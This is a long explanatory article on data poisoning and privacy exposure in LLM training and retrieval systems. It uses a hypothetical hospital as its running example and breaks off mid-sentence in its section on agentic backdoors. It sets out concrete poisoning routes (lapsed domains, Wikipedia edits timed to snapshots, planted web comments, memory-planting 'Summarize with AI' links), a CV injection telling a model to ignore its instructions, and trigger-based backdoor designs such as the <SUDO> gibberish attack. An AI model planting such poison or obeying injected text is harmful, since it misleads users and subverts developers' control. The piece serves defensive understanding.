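# Data poisoning of AI training and retrieval sources, and synthetic data as a protection for private records

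## How language models use outside data, and how it can be poisoned or exposed

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece (a token) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers train it on enormous collections of documents that other people wrote, and many applications also look up further documents when a user asks a question. Someone can plant false or malicious text where a developer or an application will pick it up, which is called data poisoning. The model's output can also reveal private text from these documents, such as a medical letter, to someone with no right to read it. One proposed protection is to replace private records with synthetic ones, which are artificial records that resemble the originals.

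### Training

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in text that developers mostly collect from the web. A model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of the available computing power, according to an estimate cited in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can read that much text before training. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen dataset to fit it to a task or bring its answers closer to what people want. Different organisations often carry out these stages, so a company that fine-tunes a model may never have seen its pretraining data.

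A hypothetical hospital group has 50,000 discharge letters, the summaries its doctors write when patients go home. The group wants to fine-tune an existing model on the letters so that it can draft new ones in the group's standard format. It also wants to make the letters searchable, along with medical guidance published by outside bodies, so that staff can ask questions and get answers based on those documents.

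### One question through a retrieval system

The searchable collection is called a retrieval source, and answering from it is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, from the raw sources to the delivered answer. Suppose a ward doctor asks how long patients should take blood thinners after a hip replacement.

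Most of the processing happens before the doctor types anything. Software splits every document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. At eight passages per letter, the hospital's letters alone produce 400,000 passages. A separate embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A database stores the embeddings alongside the passages.

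When the question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding too and looks for the nearest passages. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage p it is

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖),

where the top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. With lists of only three numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8, 0) score 0.96, while a passage at (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36 and loses.

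The system keeps the top few passages, sometimes after another model has re-sorted a longer list of candidates. It adds them to the language model's input with the developer's instructions and the doctor's question, and the model generates its answer from the combined text. If the top-ranked passage comes from guidance that recommends five weeks, the answer will probably be five weeks.

Only five of the more than 400,000 passages reach the model, so a single planted passage can change the answer. It must rank among the five for this question and give a wrong duration in a form that the model repeats. In PoisonedRAG, one of the attacks that Xu and colleagues survey, the attacker builds passages to meet both conditions.

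### Poisoning and its neighbours

Data poisoning, in the broad sense, means deliberately adding or altering data so that a system that trains on it or retrieves it misbehaves. Security bodies define the term differently. Vassilev and colleagues use it only for training data and classify tampering with a retrieval source as prompt injection. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance for developers, uses a wider definition in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, which covers tampering with pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data.

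Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers define poisoning inconsistently. Some mean only tampering with data that the victim later trains on. Others include attackers who train a model themselves and hand over a sabotaged version, which the review calls model poisoning. The definition matters when interpreting an experiment, because an attacker who controls the whole training procedure can do far more than one who can only insert a few documents.

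Corrupted data is a broader category than poisoned data. It includes any data that is wrong or harmful, whether or not anyone intended it. A doctor who types 50 mg instead of 5 mg in a discharge letter has corrupted it without attacking anyone, though the error can mislead the next reader just as a deliberate change would. Typing errors occur more or less at random, while an attacker chooses the topic and wording and can test drafts against known filters. Fendley and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks, in which every altered training example still has an answer that a human checker would call correct, so proofreading for mistakes would not find them.

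In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in text that a language model will process. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system passes CVs to a model for scoring, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model follows the instruction because it receives the developer's instructions and the CV as a single sequence of tokens and doesn't enforce a boundary between them. This type of attack, in which the attacker only writes a document that the system later processes, is called indirect prompt injection.

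A poisoned page of medical guidance can give the wrong duration for blood thinners in ordinary clinical prose without containing any instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss it. Xu and colleagues likewise argue that detecting injected instructions may limit the harm once a passage reaches the model, but does not by itself keep poisoned documents out of the collection. False claims and injected commands can also overlap, since one planted document can contain both.

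In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request to get past the developer's restrictions on the model's output. In poisoning and indirect injection, the user is more often the victim. The categories can overlap, since poisoned training data can give a model a secret phrase that works as a jailbreak for any request, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite.

### Backdoors, shifted beliefs and general damage

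Some attackers want to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a meaningless string (early attacks on language models used "cf") or something subtler, such as a type of sentence structure. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, has described a simple kind of poisoned document. It starts with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. A model trained on enough of these documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

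Other attackers want to change what the model's answers state or favour, without using a trigger. Someone who floods a guidance collection with pages favouring one manufacturer's drug wants every doctor who asks about that class of drug to get a biased answer. An ordinary question is enough to get the biased answer, so the attacker never has to alter the doctor's input.

The crudest aim is general damage, such as making a model worse overall or a RAG system refuse legitimate questions. An attacker can combine aims, as in Anthropic's experiment, where the model produced gibberish only when a trigger appeared.

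These aims differ in how easily a developer would notice them. Broad damage should show up in any routine test. A shifted belief shows up only if someone tests that topic, and a backdoor can leave all ordinary test scores unchanged. Researchers therefore usually report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended result occurs. If the trigger is added to 200 questions and the model shows the planted behaviour in 180, the rate is 90%. Clean performance is how well the same model does on untouched inputs. An attack that severely lowers clean performance is easier to spot, so it is less of a threat than a high success rate alone suggests.

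### Removing poison

A retrieval source is comparatively easy to repair. Once the hospital finds the doctored page, it can delete the page along with its passages and embeddings, and the system will answer the next question from what is left. OWASP recommends keeping user-supplied information in such a database partly because developers can change it without retraining the model. However, finding the page is hard, and deleting it does not correct the answers that doctors have already acted on or copied into new letters.

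Deleting a poisoned letter from the training folder does not change a model already trained on it, because training blends the influence of all the documents into the same set of parameters. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two ways of removing that influence. Exact unlearning means retraining without the bad data, either from scratch or from a copy of the model saved at an earlier point. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters to cancel the influence of particular records, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. Further training on clean data may not remove the influence either. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both ordinary fine-tuning and additional safety training.

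How hard this is for the hospital to fix depends on where the poison was added. If it was among the 50,000 letters, the group can repeat the fine-tuning from the original model, which is a modest job. If it was in the pretraining data, the group can do little except change models or wait for the developer to fix it.

### Exposed records and synthetic ones

Records can leak from the same two places. A model sometimes memorises parts of its training text, and a user who types the opening of a discharge letter may get the rest of it back, including the patient's name and diagnosis. Private information can also leak without the full text. Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a given record was in the private dataset, and if the dataset comes from an addiction clinic, membership alone reveals sensitive medical information.

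With retrieval, a model can reveal a letter it never memorised, because the letter appears word for word in its input. Similarity search ranks passages by meaning, regardless of who is asking, unless the developers add a check. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* warns that data can leak between groups of users who share a database, and that attackers can sometimes recover much of the source text from the embeddings. Xu and colleagues define disclosure as releasing or reconstructing protected text beyond what a policy permits. Under that definition, the hospital could let its letters inform a statement like "most of our hip patients went home with five weeks of treatment" and still forbid the model to quote one.

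A synthetic record is an artificial record made to resemble real ones and be used in their place. The hospital could have a generator produce 50,000 artificial letters about plausible but nonexistent patients, then fine-tune on those, so that the model staff use would never have trained on a real letter. But the generator itself was trained on real letters or given them as input, and if it copies from them, the artificial letters can still leak private details. Researchers are therefore interested in combining synthetic data with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a procedure's output.

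Synthetic letters suit the fine-tuning plan much better than the retrieval plan. A model can learn the format of a discharge letter from invented patients, but a doctor who asks what medication Mrs Jones went home with needs her real letter. The retrieval plan therefore has to protect records by controlling who can retrieve them.

Poisoning threatens the integrity of the hospital's answers, meaning whether staff can rely on them. Exposure threatens confidentiality, and either can happen without the other. If someone tampers with the outside guidance on blood thinners, the doctor gets the wrong duration even if the hospital has locked down its patient letters perfectly or replaced them all with synthetic ones. The model could also recite a patient letter to a stranger when the guidance is sound and every letter is accurate. A check on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from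 and who has changed it, would have passed that letter because it was genuine. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real-world incidents for its current list of the ten main risks to language model applications, which has separate entries for the two problems. Sensitive information disclosure ranks second, behind prompt injection, and data and model poisoning is further down, as SC Media reported in *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

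### Kinds of evidence

Research on these threats relies on six kinds of evidence, which answer different questions. In field measurement, researchers examine real datasets, websites and incidents and count what they find. This can show that bad data gets in, but usually not how it affected a model. To measure that effect, researchers use controlled training, in which they train models that differ only in the poison or in some other chosen respect. Anthropic and its partners trained 72 models, at four sizes up to 13 billion parameters and with different amounts of poison and clean data, including three models for each set-up to allow for chance. This design gives good evidence of cause and effect for the models and behaviours tested. Anthropic leaves open whether larger models or more harmful behaviours would follow the same pattern.

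In a simulated attack, researchers build a system, such as a RAG application, and try to break it. If they succeed, they have shown that the attack works for someone with the access they assumed, which may be more than a real attacker would get. Comparing success rates across experiments is risky. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field routinely can't be compared because they rest on different assumptions and methods.

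A privacy proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including unknown ones, but its guarantee no longer holds if an assumption fails. In an audit by attack, the auditor tries to extract records or infer membership, often after planting canaries, which are artificial records used to test for leaks. Recovering a canary proves a leak of at least a certain size, but a failed attack is inconclusive because a better attack might succeed. Usefulness tests measure utility, or how well synthetic data serves the purpose the real data was meant for. The hospital might fine-tune one model on real letters and another on synthetic ones, then have doctors grade drafts from both without knowing which model wrote them. Equal grades would be evidence that the synthetic letters work as training material, but they wouldn't show whether any of those letters repeats a real patient's history.

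## How bad data gets in, from field measurements and recorded incidents

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an outsider to alter that data. Both exploit the delay between when someone checks a web page and when the page is copied into a training set.

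### Expired domains and timed edits

Many big image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright stop the maintainers from distributing the pictures, so each user downloads them from the original websites, sometimes years later. By then, some of the sites' domain names have lapsed. Anyone can buy such a domain and serve any picture at the old address, and every later download will include it. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million images, for $60 a year. When Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, the model mislabelled a chosen picture 60% of the time.

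For "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged every request for an image. They returned an error message each time, so they did not poison anyone else's data. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched for earlier attackers by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, the only real match was a domain speculator showing adverts. A check of a few thousand domains in LAION-400M found nothing malicious.

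Maintainers can defend against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them. However, a strict check would discard many harmless images along with any poisoned ones, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million Conceptual Captions images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

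The other method works on Wikipedia, which bars crawlers from its live pages and publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, so an edit at a random time would rarely end up in a snapshot. But the English edition's snapshots start on the 1st and 20th of each month and go through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore predict when the copying will reach article i:

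tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, and the bracketed term is the time the previous snapshot took to reach the same article. If that was seven hours, the attacker edits the article a little under seven hours into the new snapshot. A volunteer may revert the edit soon after, but the snapshot permanently keeps the false version.

These predictions were mostly right to within about half an hour. Edit records covering 18 months showed that about a third of reversions take longer than an hour. From these two findings, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in other languages. They never edited Wikipedia to test this, and they expect that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below those rates. One remedy they proposed to Wikipedia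 is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply the moderators' corrections before releasing it. In their data, moderators catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day.

### Comment sections

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages from all over the web, and nobody can buy or edit more than a sliver of those sites. Many of them do let strangers post comments, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set, by multiplying three probabilities:

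P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Comments appeared on 3.4%, or about 6,200, of the 181,857 pages scanned from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive.

For the second, they replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with short planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the program that Dolma 3's developers used to extract plain text from web pages, and it kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

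The third covers several filters in a row. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% of the pages passed every filter. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%, because the filters score each page as a whole and the planted text is a small part of it.

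The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. This is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3.

Anthropic and its partners created a backdoor with as few as 250 poisoned documents in their training experiments. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many documents into the corpus. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who looked for comment sections first would need to post only about 6,500 comments, which automated software could easily do.

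This may overstate the attacker's chances. In a larger tally by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, accepted comments from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and they were otherwise typical, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03% and the number of pages to try would rise above 800,000. Spam filters that don't show up in a saved page would raise that number further. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test installation of WordPress, the most common platform, so they did not measure how many comments real sites would block.

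They also tested only one filtering pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. An attacker can, however, test planted text against filters that developers have published. Graf and colleagues tried this by having a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but the rewritten comments did not pass significantly more often.

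Advertisements fail as a route for poisoned text, even though anyone can pay to put them on thousands of sites. When a crawler saves a page without running its scripts, as Common Crawl's does, the advertising slot is usually still empty, because the auction for it happens only when a browser loads the page. Graf and colleagues examined over a million slots in saved pages and found no text adverts. When they reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, which the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, all of it Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. The test left out sponsored articles and adverts that a site's owner places by hand, which may well remain in saved pages but are harder to buy in bulk.

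### Fine-tuning data and shared models

An attacker who targets fine-tuning needs access to fewer documents, and more people have that access than developers might expect. Many developers start from public instruction datasets, which are collections of example requests and answers. Anyone can upload one to a sharing site, and a developer may merge several without reading them through. Companies also pay contractors to write and grade answers, and a contractor could slip the same odd pattern into hundreds of examples. Some chatbots collect user ratings, and if the developer trains on them, a group with many accounts can keep rewarding the answers it wants. Developers also train AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools, on recordings of other agents using live websites. If an attacker plants text on one of those websites, it can steer the recorded agent and so end up in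 the training data.

There is little public evidence of how often any of this happens, partly because companies rarely publish their fine-tuning data. Recent work from Microsoft instead shows what an attacker could do through the sharing sites. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands on its user's computer. Coding agents are an attractive target because they execute programs as well as write them, whereas a backdoor in an ordinary chatbot produces bad text that a person still has to act on.

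An attacker does not need to poison data if people will download a model from a stranger. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could plant a backdoor in a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units inside it. Fendley and colleagues would class this as model poisoning. According to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026), Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in practice. The hospital in the earlier example therefore needs to know who last changed the model it plans to fine-tune, as well as vet its 50,000 letters.

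### Collections that AI systems search

To poison a retrieval source, an attacker needs only permission to add a document, and many organisations grant it without treating it as a security matter. Anyone can publish a web page for an AI search tool to find. Any employee with an account can usually edit the company wiki. Customers write support tickets, which the company may store so that an assistant can look up past solutions. Suppliers and clients send files that end up on shared drives. A system may also treat comments and reviews by strangers as reliable because they appear on a reputable website.

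The best field count concerns agent memory, the notes that an AI assistant keeps about its user and adds to later conversations. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found links to AI assistants containing 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant something in this memory. Typically a company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a ready-made prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. A doctor who clicked such a button on a drug maker's page might weeks later get answers that favour the company's products, without knowing why.

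All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. They could build the buttons with free tools advertised as marketing aids. Microsoft counted attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in its own Copilot assistant.

### Sabotage as protest

Other people want to damage AI systems and say so openly. The Poison Fountain project, which launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors, which the project's members hope will teach models to write worse code. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, repeats an anonymous insider's claim that the members work for major US AI companies. The project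 clearly exists and has stated its aim, but the claim about its members rests on that source alone. Landymore also leaves open how many site owners will join and whether AI companies can easily filter the code out.

Members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after a bite from the vice president, who according to the post had himself died two days earlier, aged 205. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reported in August that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary had for a while repeated the false cause and date of Trump's death. The error has since disappeared. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the content is clearly satire. That is reasonable for human readers, but it shows why a website's own moderation can't be relied on to protect AI systems that use its content.

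The underlying model almost certainly did not change, although AdNews describes the summary tool as having absorbed the story. A search tool summarises pages it has just found, and the false answer appeared and vanished within weeks, which would be unusually fast for something a model had learned in training. The distinction matters because false text is much easier to remove from a retrieval source than from a trained model. Researchers can check where the false answer came from by asking the same question with search switched off. If the false answer goes away, it came from retrieval.

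### The Pravda network

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open language model, reports that VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024, and that later investigators counted over 3.6 million articles from that year. Few people seem to read the articles. The Decoder cites traffic data that put one of the sites below 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) recounts a February 2025 warning from the American Sunlight Project, a group that tracks disinformation, that the network seemed to be targeting chatbots rather than readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

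The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions, chose obscure ones, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

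Researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in two cities, using four separate sessions of each chatbot per city, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and just four of those used it to support the false claim. All 34 came from questions about obscure details, and none came from the three questions about well-known, widely debunked claims.

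Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is mostly data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search finds whatever is left. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have turned up across all kinds of questions. This is decent evidence against a broad effect on what chatbots say, but weaker evidence about anyone's intentions, because a propagandist can look for a void and fill it on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. The test was also small, with questions in English only, all asked on one day in April 2025. And because citations reflect what a chatbot retrieved, we can't use them to determine whether Pravda articles changed any model during training.

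Later audits have produced wildly different rates:

- In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each. GDI, which monitors disinformation, had deliberately picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage.
- The think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% rebutted them directly, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).
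- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe an automated audit on a larger scale. They found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, and less still when the question is a general one about Ukraine. When the models did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The rate is high when researchers ask about topics that only propagandists have written about, and low when they ask what ordinary people might ask. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often users ask the first kind of question, so these percentages don't measure a typical user's chance of getting propaganda.

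*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their Russian answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise as the election approached, suggesting that it depended more on how the assistants choose sources in each language than on a campaign timed for the vote.

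It is harder to trace a false answer to a specific planted falsehood. In March 2026, fake videos showed two rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan later asked four chatbots whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him, and 11 of the 24 answers were yes (*How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, 2026). They treat these answers as evidence that the fake videos influenced the chatbots. But one answer they quote names a different musician, Serj Tankian, and they could find no such criticism involving him. That answer may have been a plausible guess about a famous Armenian-American singer.

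There is strong evidence that AI search tools retrieve Kremlin-aligned pages, but only weak evidence that these pages have altered models through training. The developers of TildeOpen were concerned enough about training to remove the Pravda network's domains from their data, and they know of no earlier model whose developers had filtered for Russian state propaganda in this way. However, blocking domains catches only some of the propaganda. For *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had trained coders label 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a list of known propaganda sites missed most of the results that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. Many of the missed results were on mainstream sites.

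### Attacks that nobody sees

Most recorded incidents involve people who made little effort to hide. The Reddit group posts in public, the companies put their prompts in links that anyone can read, and the Pravda sites are open to every researcher. A competent attacker planting a backdoor would try to hide it, and the victim might never find out, since backdoored models "behave normally under almost all conditions", according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Banerjee argues that, with sabotage in general, we never hear about the most successful operations because victims don't like to admit to them and attackers have no reason to advertise them.

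Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners and images that had changed with them. Their search would miss a site owner who swapped his own images or a hacker who broke into someone else's server. Their finding is good evidence that nobody was exploiting expired domains on a large scale in 2022, but we can't use it to estimate how many datasets contain poison from other sources.

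Counting the poisoned samples in a dataset doesn't measure the harm they cause. A developer that found 250 planted comments in its corpus would still need controlled training runs to learn whether they had changed the model.

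## What poisoned data does to a model in training experiments

In controlled training experiments, researchers compare a poisoned model with a matching clean one. To test for a backdoor, they run both models with and without the trigger. If the backdoor works, only the poisoned model misbehaves, and only when the trigger is present.

Without a model fine-tuned on clean data for comparison, researchers can mistake the effects of fine-tuning for those of the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%. The score of a copy fine-tuned without any poison fell further, to 50%, so the fine-tuning itself caused the drop.

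Researchers also repeat a set-up several times if they have the resources, because the model's random starting numbers and the random order of its training data can affect the result.

### 250 documents in pretraining

Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly used 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison, which few attackers could get into a corpus. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more data.

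In an experiment by Anthropic and its partners, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, with three runs for each number of documents.

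They used the gibberish backdoor described earlier and measured its effect with perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the text before it. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text is noticeably worse.

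The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250, regardless of model size. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and still learned the backdoor.

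The timing also supports the idea that the attack takes a fixed number of poisoned documents, whatever the model's size. In Anthropic's charts, the gibberish starts about a quarter of the way through training with 500 poisoned documents and about halfway through with 250. In both cases, most of the models had been trained on 100 to 150 poisoned documents by then, so a total of 100 was probably just too few. The results still varied somewhat with model size. With 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor last, and its perplexity rose by only about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others.

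Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which switches the model's output from English to German. To save money, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

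### Poison in a fine-tuning set

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when the trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples into anything from 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones and ran each set-up five times. The amount of clean data made little difference. A short formula fits their results closely:

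success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 61% in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in a dataset of 100,000. To get back to 61% in the larger dataset, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one shouldn't be trusted far outside the range they tested.

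The hospital's 50,000 discharge letters fall within that range. If a backdoor in them behaved like this one, 50 poisoned letters, only 0.1% of the collection, could be enough.

Souly and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples without seeing how the training works. The German backdoor's success rate rose above 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The backdoor for harmful requests needed more poisoned examples than it had in Llama. OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method, so the reason is unclear.

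The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. On GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. So although the number stays nearly constant as clean data grows, a developer can't use it as a universal safety limit.

### Why the count matters more than the share

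The likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Each poisoned example strengthens the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour, while adding clean data makes the poison rarer but provides almost no counterexamples. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution.

General damage is different, because clean and poisoned text then pull the same predictions in different directions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched models with larger shares of poison than backdoor experiments use and measured their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

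Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the share of poison and C is a constant.

The simplest theory predicts that a = 2. Training on clean data brings the model's error to a minimum, and a small share of poison shifts the parameters away from that point by a distance proportional to ε. Near a minimum, error grows with the square of the distance, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and during training. They attribute this to rare examples that carry much of the useful information in language data. Whatever the exponent, an attacker who wants to make a model generally worse has to supply more poison as the clean data grows, while the gibberish backdoor needed 250 documents regardless of the amount of clean data.

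### Order and further clean training

In the fine-tuning tests, poison worked best when spread evenly through the data. When Souly and colleagues put it all at the start, the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor, which almost never worked after 100,000 of them. Poison at the end worked if there were about 100 or more poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but it had little effect when they lowered the learning rate during training.

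Timing mattered less in pretraining. The researchers trained copies of Pythia on poisoned data, starting from versions saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and near the end, and kept the learning rate the same. All three learned the German backdoor within four fully poisoned batches. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, even though the attack's success rate had been close to 100% each time.

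Souly and colleagues ran a small simulation of the post-training that turns a pretrained model into a product, but not the full process. They trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in Pythia. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a real developer wouldn't know what to target.

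### Backdoors that survived in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the longer test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with up to 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents that type commands into a computer. The post-training used no poisoned data and had three stages. The models learned first from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, and finally by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward on practice tasks. The backdoor made the agent run a program the attacker chose on the user's machine.

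They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was ordinary text that can turn up in a user's own request, in this case a certain type of file path. For each test request they let the agent try 32 times and counted a success if the planted command appeared at least once. After all the post-training, the average success rates over three runs were:

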